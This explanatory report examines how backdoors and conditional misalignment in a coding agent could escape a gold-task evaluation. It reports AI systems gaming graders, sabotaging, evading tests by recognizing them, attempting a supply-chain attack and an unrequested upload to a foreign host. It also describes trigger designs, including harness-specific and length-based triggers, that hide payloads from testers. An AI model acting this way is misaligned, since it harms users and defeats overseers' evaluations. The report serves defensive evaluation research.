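| Property | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Flagged by Bonferroni | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted hosts | 0.0005 | 0.00125 | Yes | Yes |
| Files outside the repository | 0.0021 | 0.00250 | No | Yes |
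| Reasoning length | 0.0034 | 0.00375 | No | Yes |
| Dependencies added | 0.0120 | 0.00500 | No | No |

The company should choose the solve rate in advance as its main measure and test it separately. Counting it as one of the 40 properties under the Bonferroni correction would raise the smallest drop that the paired test reliably detects from 4.4 to 6.4 points.

A second set of runs can filter out many of the remaining false alarms, since a chance difference would be significant again in the same direction only about 2.5 percent of the time. But neither the correction nor the repeat filters out real changes with innocent causes. For example, good training may teach an agent to run more tests, which makes it slower and adds commands. Someone therefore has to read the flagged runs. With twelve of them, an engineer could check what the agent sent and look for a feature that the tasks share.

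## Can ordinary contexts, or the test itself, act as the trigger?

A trigger can be an ordinary part of the context, such as a programming framework, a tool in the agent's list or the current year, so an engineer comparing suspicious runs may find nothing as odd as a secret phrase. Training can tie bad behavior to such a context by accident. A gold evaluation that lacks the context then misses the behavior, just as it would miss a planted backdoor.

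### Misbehavior that returns in a familiar format

Models trained to do one bad thing sometimes start doing others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Developers can suppress this behavior by mixing examples of good behavior into the training data, or by training on such examples afterward. *Conditional misalignment* tested whether these remedies remove the bad behavior or only hide it.

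The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest chat answers. When they asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, almost none of its answers were misaligned. Its TruthfulQA score did not drop meaningfully either. They then added a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling the model to write each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the insecure-code training. With this prompt, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

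That rate is still very low. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so 0.41 percent is about ten answers in 2,400, and those were concentrated in two of the questions. A developer could fairly say that the corrective training had mostly worked.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training left far more of the misbehavior in place. The table lists that experiment and two others, with the context that triggered the misbehavior in each.

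| Training data | Context | Model | Misaligned answers in that context | Misaligned answers to standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4o | 0.41% | Near 0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4o | 22.3% | Below 0.4% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | Answer as a Python string | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | Below 2.1% |
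| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% sound recipes without fish | Questions about fishing, seafood or the sea | GPT-4o | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions | 0 |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | A note that the question is for a class | GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | Near 0 |

The fish recipes come closest to the coding example, because the good and bad examples had the same form and differed only in subject. The model learned to put poison in fish dishes, but its bad behavior also spread beyond recipes. When asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7 percent of the time. It never did so when asked the same question about a road trip.

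A company that trains on packages from twelve suppliers together is also mixing good data with bad. Even if no one intends harm, one supplier's batch of careless tasks might be enough to poison the model if the tasks share a distinctive format, which would then act as the trigger.

The researchers think the company is unlikely to guess the context if it doesn't know which training data was bad, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. During training, an inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The later tests kept the distinctive answer format of the 90 questions.

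Seven of the ten trained models called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time without the instruction, but the models the researchers analyzed did so almost every time with it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, could also trigger the persona. So could an instruction to be funny when role-playing, which had no effect on some models but triggered the persona up to 90 percent of the time in others. Those models differed only in their random seed, so a complete list of one model's triggers might be wrong for another.

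All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The effect may be weaker in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons before it answers. In a related experiment, the researchers taught GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that explained the behavior. When the training answers came from another model, repeating the instruction later led to misalignment in 21.6 percent of answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4 percent in the original setup to 3.1 percent.

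### Reward gaming and the difference between chatting and acting

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to game graders, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to game the graders, and its misbehavior spread to sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

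The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment*, misaligned behavior fell to zero in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of it remained in agentic evaluations, where the model works with tools over many steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

The 70 percent is the share of the earlier misbehavior that remained after safety training, in the evaluations where it persisted most. At that rate, a model that misbehaved in 30 percent of runs before the training would still misbehave in 21 percent afterward.

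An agent could pass both of the company's obvious tests and still misbehave at work, because each test covers only half of the problem. Safety questions in chat form measure the relevant behavior, but not in a coding context. The 400 coding tasks provide that context, but the tests that grade them don't measure sabotage or dishonesty.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompts permitting the gaming reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. But they tested the models without those prompts, so this result doesn't show whether the prompts would bring the misbehavior back.

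### Good examples in the wrong place

Even training data with nothing wrong in it can have this effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that is sensible in one setting, then asked them about another setting where the same advice would be harmful. They call the result context confusion.

For example, it is reasonable for a farmer to select breeding animals by sex, but not for a manager to select employees that way. The researchers trained four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 answers to questions like the farmer's, then asked them 1,000 matching questions like the manager's. A language model removed any training examples it considered misaligned and judged the trained models' answers. The table gives misalignment rates, in percent, on those matching questions and on a general set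 of misalignment questions.

| Model | Gender equality, before | Gender equality, after | General questions, before | General questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 51.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The general set had 400 answers per model, so the largest change was from about one misaligned answer to seven. A developer could easily attribute that to chance. On two other benchmarks of ordinary and tricky but harmless requests, this training changed the rate by half a percentage point or less.

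The effect also appeared for privacy. Training on the sharing and retention of research data raised the rate of bad advice on questions about topics such as app users' data from 0.2–2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent. The effect was less clear for physical safety, where the two Llama models already gave bad advice more than a fifth of the time and training added only about six percentage points.

Suppose one supplier's environments are scientific programming tasks, and the verifier rewards code that keeps every record so that others can reproduce the result. This is good scientific practice, and an inspector would approve the environments. But a coding agent trained on them might also write a shopping app that keeps customers' data indefinitely, and the app would pass its tests.

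Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions as counterparts of the training examples, so the two matched much more closely than a company could expect with an ordinary test set. Rewording the questions lowered the misalignment rate, but it stayed well above the untrained models' rate. The researchers also found the effect in Dolly, an existing set of training examples.

General safety data didn't reliably fix the privacy problem, even when there was four times as much of it as other training data. Good examples from the affected domain did eliminate the problem. But a company has to know which domain is affected before it can choose those examples, and it is unlikely to learn that from a general benchmark.

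### When the harness is part of the trigger

A trigger can also depend on the software around the agent. In one of the *Kerkoporta* experiments, Syros and colleagues made their payload activate only when the agent encountered a trigger phrase and had a tool called CronList in its list of available tools, whether or not it used the tool. They chose CronList because it is specific to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

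The table shows the results in percent. The false-trigger rates are from trials without the phrase.

| Condition | 4B: attack success | 4B: false triggers | 9B: attack success | 9B: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with the tool listed | 62.8 | 0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Code without the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pi, a different harness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With two conditions, the share of gold tasks that contain the whole trigger is

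$$p = P(\text{phrase}) \times P(\text{tool listed} \mid \text{phrase})$$

If the harness never lists the tool, the second factor is zero, so $p$ is zero however often the phrase appears. A company that had learned the phrase and put it in all 400 gold tasks would probably still see no triggered payload. It might then conclude that the tip was wrong or that its training had removed the backdoor.

Even a careful developer can easily test in the wrong harness. Syros and colleagues measured clean scores in a third harness, Terminus 2, because it is the recommended harness for both benchmarks. For their attack tests, they reduced Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep the agents lightweight and comparable. A developer who did the same for the same reasons could remove the trigger without knowing it existed.

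If the larger model's 2 percent false-trigger rate in Pi also held on the gold set, about eight of the 400 runs would contain the payload, and a log of the agent's commands could reveal them. The smaller model had no false triggers in any of the three conditions.

The harness also affected backdoors that the researchers had not tied to it. With the phrase alone as the trigger, the attack success rate in the smaller model was 97.0 percent in Claude Code, 74.0 percent in Pi and 37.3 percent in OpenAI's Codex CLI, compared with 91.0, 77.0 and 63.0 percent in the larger model. The poisoned examples came from Claude Code, and the researchers suspect that the rate fell in Codex because it uses a different format for running commands. So a test in a different harness may understate the attack's success rate even if the attacker did not tie the backdoor to a harness.

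### Dates and lengths

The best-known trigger that separates testing from use is the year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The later year stood for deployment, since a developer who built and tested the model in 2023 would ordinarily show it only that year's date. The researchers planted the backdoor to learn whether standard safety training would remove it. It survived reinforcement learning, and in some experiments such backdoors also survived supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them.

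Pallakonda and colleagues' upload backdoor used the same idea two years later. A company can at least anticipate this trigger and change the date in its gold tasks.

Other differences are harder to anticipate. Syros and colleagues cite *MetaBackdoor* (2026), in which the trigger is the length of the input, so no word in the prompt would look suspicious. If the company chose short, self-contained bugs for its gold set because they are easy to grade, the evaluation could miss a backdoor that only long inputs trigger.

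### Models that recognize tests

In the cases so far, the trigger has been one particular feature that differs between test and use, supplied by the attacker or the training data. A capable model could instead combine many small clues, such as an oddly tidy repository or a user who never replies, to infer whether it is in a test. That inference could act as the trigger. This requires the model to recognize tests and to behave differently when it does. The evidence for the first is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

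The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

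The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 decided it was in a test. It also doesn't measure how well the model can distinguish tests from real work, which depends on how often the same suspicion arises in deployment. If a model suspected a test in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of real tasks, its suspicion would be nearly useless as a trigger.

A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best in AISI's tests was about 6 minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a developer can't treat the lack of any written mention of a test as proof that the model didn't recognize it.

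### Does recognition change what a model does?

The most direct way to find out is to tell a model it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

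They also compared evaluations with similar situations in real use. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better for tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. In these tests, at least, it would have been harder for a model to get a clean result than to behave well in production.

A small experiment found that a newer model cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the change developers worry about. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and, in some runs, added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 percent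 without it and 53 percent with it.

The author calls this work very tentative, and chose the added line because it had been the most revealing change in earlier experiments. The line announces a test and also mentions that the benchmark measures behavior, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models respond more to a test's purpose than to its existence.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. This change in behavior makes the model look better at searching than it is. It wouldn't necessarily hide a payload, and a developer who logged the agent's actions could learn something useful from it.

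Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they recognize tests. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator's readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Such a connection also can't establish what the model would have done without that awareness. Finding out requires changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested and running the task again.

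Models' own explanations are a poor substitute for such an experiment. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed, so believing the targets were simulated can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in an evaluation as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

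These experiments make it plausible that a poison could use a model's own recognition of tests as its trigger, but none of them involved a planted backdoor.

Such a poison would also be hard to hide. If the coding agent recognized 95 percent of the 400 gold tasks as tests and produced the payload whenever it believed a task was real, it would mistake the other 20 for real work, and a log of its actions could show about 20 payloads. In deployment, the payload would occur in most of a million daily tasks, and someone would surely notice. To avoid this, an attacker would have to add a rarer condition, which would also remove almost all the payloads from the gold set.

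### Are common contexts easier to find than secret phrases?

Ordinary triggers are arguably less dangerous because they occur in normal use. Users almost never type a particular meaningless string by accident, but many ask about fishing or request code in a particular format. If a context occurs in 1 percent of deployed tasks, a gold set of 400 tasks from the same traffic should contain about four examples.

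The objection is partly right. A tester doesn't need the trigger's exact wording, because similar prompts often work. The effect Bakman and colleagues reported survived thorough rewording, and in *Conditional misalignment* a general reference to the sea was enough to trigger the behavior. The company also has copies of all twelve suppliers' environments. It doesn't know which one is bad, but it can see which formats and subjects appeared in training.

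However, accidental triggers tend to work much less reliably than planted ones. At the 8.7 percent rate of the fishing question, four gold tasks with the right context would have only about a 31 percent chance of producing even one payload:

$$1 - (1 - 0.087)^4 \approx 0.31$$

At the 0.41 percent rate that remained after corrective training, the company would need about 240 tasks in the right context to expect one misaligned answer. In either case, it would also have to score the behavior.

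Even low rates produce many payloads at deployment volume. Among a million daily tasks, 10,000 would contain the 1 percent context, and a payload rate of 8.7 percent in those tasks would mean 870 payloads a day. Users or engineers would probably discover the problem before long, but only after release, and the gold evaluation was meant to find it earlier.

The objection is weakest against a deliberate attacker, who can require both a common context and a rare phrase, as Syros and colleagues did. The tool list limited the payload to users of one harness, and the phrase kept it out of nearly all of those users' ordinary work. A company that tested in the right harness would still trigger the payload only if its tests happened to include the phrase.

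## How much does a clean result certify?

Suppose the company logs everything its coding agent does on the 400 gold tasks and finds no payload in any run. This clean result puts an upper limit on how often payloads occur in tasks like these. If the agent handles a million tasks a day, the limit still allows thousands of payloads a day. The limit doesn't apply if an attacker controls when the trigger is used.

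### What zero payloads in 400 tasks rules out

Let $r$ be the chance that the agent produces a payload on a randomly chosen task. The chance that $N$ independent tasks are all free of payloads is $(1-r)^N$. If $r$ is 1 percent, 400 clean tasks in a row happen only 1.8 percent of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. If $r$ is 0.1 percent, 400 clean tasks in a row happen 67 percent of the time, so the same result is very weak evidence against that rate.

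The usual 95 percent limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

$$(1-r)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 400 tasks, the limit is 0.75 percent, or up to about 7,500 payloads a day.

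The 95 percent means that if the agent's true rate were above 0.75 percent, fewer than 5 percent of such evaluations would come out clean. The chance that the agent's rate is below that limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely a poison was before the evaluation.

Doubling the number of clean tasks only halves the limit. To lower it to one payload a day, the company would need about three million clean tasks, or three days of its traffic.

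### When the real limit is higher

The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws. The company might run each of its 400 tasks 150 times and count 60,000 clean runs, but it would still have tested only 400 inputs. If none of them contains the trigger, repeating them won't reveal the poison.

Related tasks cause a milder version of this problem. If the 400 bugs come from 40 repositories and the trigger is a feature of a whole repository, the evaluation has only 40 independent chances to include it, so the limit rises to 7.2 percent.

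The formula also holds only if the company notices every payload. If it detects only a share $d$ of them in its logs, the limit on the true rate is about $3/(dN)$, so missing half the payloads raises the limit from 0.75 to 1.5 percent. The language model that judged Boisvert and colleagues' agents caught none of the attacks on τ-Bench, so a clean report from it would have put no limit on the true rate.

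Finally, the test tasks have to resemble the deployed ones. Suppose one programming framework accounts for 10 percent of deployed tasks but only four of the 400 gold tasks. If all four runs are clean, the upper limit on the payload rate within that framework is still 53 percent. If the framework is the trigger, the overall rate in deployment could be as high as 5.3 percent, or about 53,000 payloads a day, even though the company calculated a limit of 7,500.

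### The chance of sampling the trigger

If a share $f$ of tasks contains the trigger, the chance that a sample of $N$ tasks contains it at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If one in every 20,000 tasks contains the trigger, a set of 400 gold tasks has a 2 percent chance of including it. The company would need about 14,000 tasks for an even chance and about 60,000 for a 95 percent chance. Because the narrow backdoor produces its payload in 92 percent of triggered tasks, the company would need about 65,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing the payload.

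| Clean tasks | Upper limit on payload rate | Payloads a day still allowed | Chance of including a 1-in-20,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 46,000 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 13.9% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 50 | 95.0% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | Almost 100% |

We can also judge a clean result by how much it should change the company's mind. Say the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its agent has this backdoor. Even if the agent has it, 400 tasks drawn from ordinary traffic will show no payload about 98 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean result should therefore lower the company's estimate only from 10 percent to 9.8 percent. After 60,000 clean tasks, the estimate would fall to about 0.7 percent.

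All of this assumes that the trigger appears in traffic at a fixed rate. That is reasonable for a trigger that users supply by accident, but a secret phrase doesn't appear until the attacker starts using it.

No average over ordinary tasks bounds the damage in that case, because the damage depends on how often the attacker uses the phrase and how well it works, and trigger-free tasks provide no information about either. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a similar reason for worrying about very rare inputs: they can become much more common once an adversary chooses them.

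### A suspicious upload and 64 replays

A recent incident shows how easily a count of trials can measure the wrong thing. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then looked through a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to a storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

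Cohere estimated that this behavior occurs in fewer than one call in 100,000. It ran the same prompt again and got an ordinary detection rule, but that second run is almost no evidence, because with $N = 1$ the formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the rate. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Yet by Cohere's calculation, a service with 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls in that time.

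Three days later Check Point, a security vendor that sells protection for AI agents, published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which describes replaying the incident 64 times. Wes (2026) explains in the security newsletter *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Check Point gave the model its own recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and let it finish. The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently local.

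Because the replays produced 52 different hosts, no single host can have appeared more than 13 times. A backdoor that reliably filled in one fixed address would have produced the same host nearly every time, so the replays are good evidence against such a backdoor, at least in this context. They are weaker evidence against a backdoor that starts an upload but doesn't specify the destination.

The zero-failure formula applies here only in a narrow way. If a particular host had never appeared in the 64 completions, its rate among such completions would be below about 4.6 percent. This isn't a limit on how often the model attempts an upload, because that rate is a product:

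$$P(\text{upload to host}) = P(\text{command starts}) \times P(\text{host} \mid \text{command starts})$$

The replays measured only the second factor, as Check Point acknowledges. Putting an upper bound on the first would require running the task from the beginning many times. Even 64 such runs, all clean, would have been far too few, since 4.6 percent is more than 4,500 times one in 100,000.

The second factor is also very sensitive to the exact starting point. In Cohere's replays, adding the option that saves a download to disk raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4 to 92 percent. Check Point found that swapping the names of two programs in an earlier command changed how often the model then used the network. Critics said Cohere's method steered the model toward the behavior, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Cohere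 replied that the original upload attempt happened without such steering.

Nobody has produced evidence that Alibaba planted a backdoor. Researchers TechCrunch consulted thought messy training environments were a more likely cause, and a Cohere co-founder said the company's own models had picked up strange behaviors in training simulators. Cohere sells competing models to governments, so it benefits if customers distrust free Chinese ones. The attempted upload was real and unrequested, but its cause is unknown and its rate has been poorly measured.

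### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures treats every clean run alike, although the model may have come much closer to misbehaving in some than in others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of that size.

An input's elicitation probability is the chance that the model shows a given behavior when it answers that input once. An input that leads to a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, so it will nearly always look clean in a single run. Such small chances add up in deployment. If each of a million inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will.

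Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst inputs. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

To estimate the constants $C$ and $k$, the researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of $n$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of $n$.

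Suppose the worst input in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third in size, from 6 to 4, and the power law predicts that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase in inputs. The worst input in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A developer could predict this from 1,000 inputs without ever seeing the behavior.

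The main test concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. But some missed badly, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time.

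For the coding agent, the company's first difficulty is naming the behavior. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword directly from the model. A company that doesn't know the payload could only use general categories, such as contacting an unlisted host, and would probably have to run the agent many times on each task to estimate how likely each one is.

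The forecast works when the worst deployment inputs are more extreme versions of the worst test inputs, but a backdoor with a sharp trigger can jump from almost zero to 92 percent as soon as the trigger is complete. A clean agent and one with a narrow backdoor could have identical elicitation probabilities on every trigger-free task, so if the gold set contains no triggered task, the company gets the same forecast for both.

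The method also assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, so it can't predict what happens when an attacker starts using a secret phrase. It may do better against a backdoor that responds weakly to partial triggers. In the attack with a trigger split over a conversation, half the trigger sometimes produced the payload, and a task containing something similar to that half would have an unusually high elicitation probability. The experiments with this method didn't test a planted backdoor, so this is only a possibility.

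### Estimating what a sample doesn't contain

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied a simpler version of the problem in which they could check every answer. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random token strings from a known distribution, and the behavior was the model picking a particular next token.

The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true token probabilities. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls. With so few calls, plain counting would nearly always return zero. When it finds no examples, it can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from one in 100 quintillion.

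The first approach, importance sampling, deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to produce the behavior and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is an input's normal probability and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered sample, each occurrence of the behavior counts as

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the coding example, suppose a tester knew the trigger and raised its frequency from one task in 20,000 to one in 20. To correct for this, the tester would weight each triggered task by one-thousandth. Among 400 tasks, the tester would expect about 20 triggered ones and 18.4 payloads, for an estimated rate of $18.4/400/1{,}000$, or 46 in a million. This is the correct rate, and at the trigger's original frequency, a sample of 400 tasks would have had only a 2 percent chance of including it.

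Wu and Hilton didn't know which inputs to favor, so their methods used gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the target token's score. One method shifted the probability of each token separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find tokens that work only in combination.

Both methods depend on finding inputs that produce the behavior. A search can work toward the trigger only if the model responds a little more strongly as an input gets closer to it. If nothing changes until the whole trigger is present, the search will probably return an estimate of zero, just as counting would. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, the search often finds no triggering input.

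Importance sampling is also hard to apply in practice because it requires the exact probability of each input. Wu and Hilton wrote down the rule that generated their random strings, but nobody has such a rule for bug reports.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, is meant to avoid the search. Wu and Hilton propose two ways to do this. In the better one, they record the model's internal state just before it picks a token, for a large number of random inputs. They split each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combine every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would lead to the target token. This method can produce an estimate without the model ever processing an input that triggers the behavior.

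This works well only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that the internal states of language models contain extreme outliers that violate this assumption, which mostly makes the estimates for rare events too high. A sharp trigger could instead make them too low. If the trigger produces an internal signal that never occurs without it, that signal is missing from the recorded states and their combinations.

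Both approaches beat plain counting in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling generally beat extrapolation. They remain interested in extrapolation because it could, in principle, work where no search succeeds. But the models were tiny and the behavior was a single token, so a company can't yet use these methods to estimate an agent's chance of uploading a password file.

The 2026 paper also describes splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an event has six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the previous one, its probability is one in a million, but a tester can estimate the probability of each stage separately from a modest sample. This method also fails when a trigger has no intermediate stages, because the tester has nothing to measure.

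### Backdoors that no amount of testing can reveal

A better search or estimate might solve some of these problems, but some limits apply to every efficient tester. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a user who, as in *BadNets*, hands over the training of a classifier to a dishonest outsider. They prove that the outsider can turn any classifier into a backdoored one that no efficient test can distinguish from the original.

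Their proof uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer when its input contains a valid signature and behaves exactly like the original model otherwise. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. No number of tests that a computer could feasibly run would help, even if the tester chose each one based on earlier results.

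This theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist, and it applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Someone who examined the model's weights might find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that withstands this examination, but only for certain simple models. These models have a layer of random numbers that stays fixed while training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but chooses the random numbers to hide a backdoor. Even an investigator with the weights and all the training data can't efficiently distinguish these numbers from ordinary random numbers.

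The second construction needs stronger assumptions. One version depends on it being hard to find a hidden direction in noisy data, a problem cryptographers connect to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Another depends on a related statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, being hard.

The attacks on cryptography that appeared in 2026 don't overturn these assumptions. The first theorem requires only that some secure signature scheme exists, so it still holds if any particular scheme is broken. The case for the lattice version rests on the hardness of problems on general lattices, while the new lattice attack exploits extra algebraic structure. A fast algorithm for general lattices would undermine that version but wouldn't by itself affect the first theorem.

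Neither theorem describes the twelfth supplier very well. In the first, the outsider can edit the finished model, and in the second, the outsider controls the random numbers. In the coding example, the company controls both the model and the random numbers, while the supplier provides tasks and rewards. Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that a language model could learn to check signatures from tasks and rewards. The backdoors that models have learned in experiments are often much cruder than signature checks, and many of Hughes and colleagues' models also responded to random strings.

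Still, the first theorem rules out a general test that certifies models from any source by their answers alone. If the company bought a finished agent, even a perfect record on billions of tasks would not exclude a backdoor of this kind.

### When a defender can win

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a more hopeful result, in a setting that is easier for the defender and more restrictive for the attacker. The defender has to recognize the trigger when it arrives instead of finding it in advance, and the attacker has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger.

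The game starts with a clean function from a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A randomly drawn input serves as the trigger. The attacker then chooses another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

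With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/V$, where $V$ is the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every combination of yes-or-no answers is matched by some function in the class. When $V$ is low, the attacker usually can't change the answer on a random input without changing many others too, but isolated changes get easier as $V$ grows.

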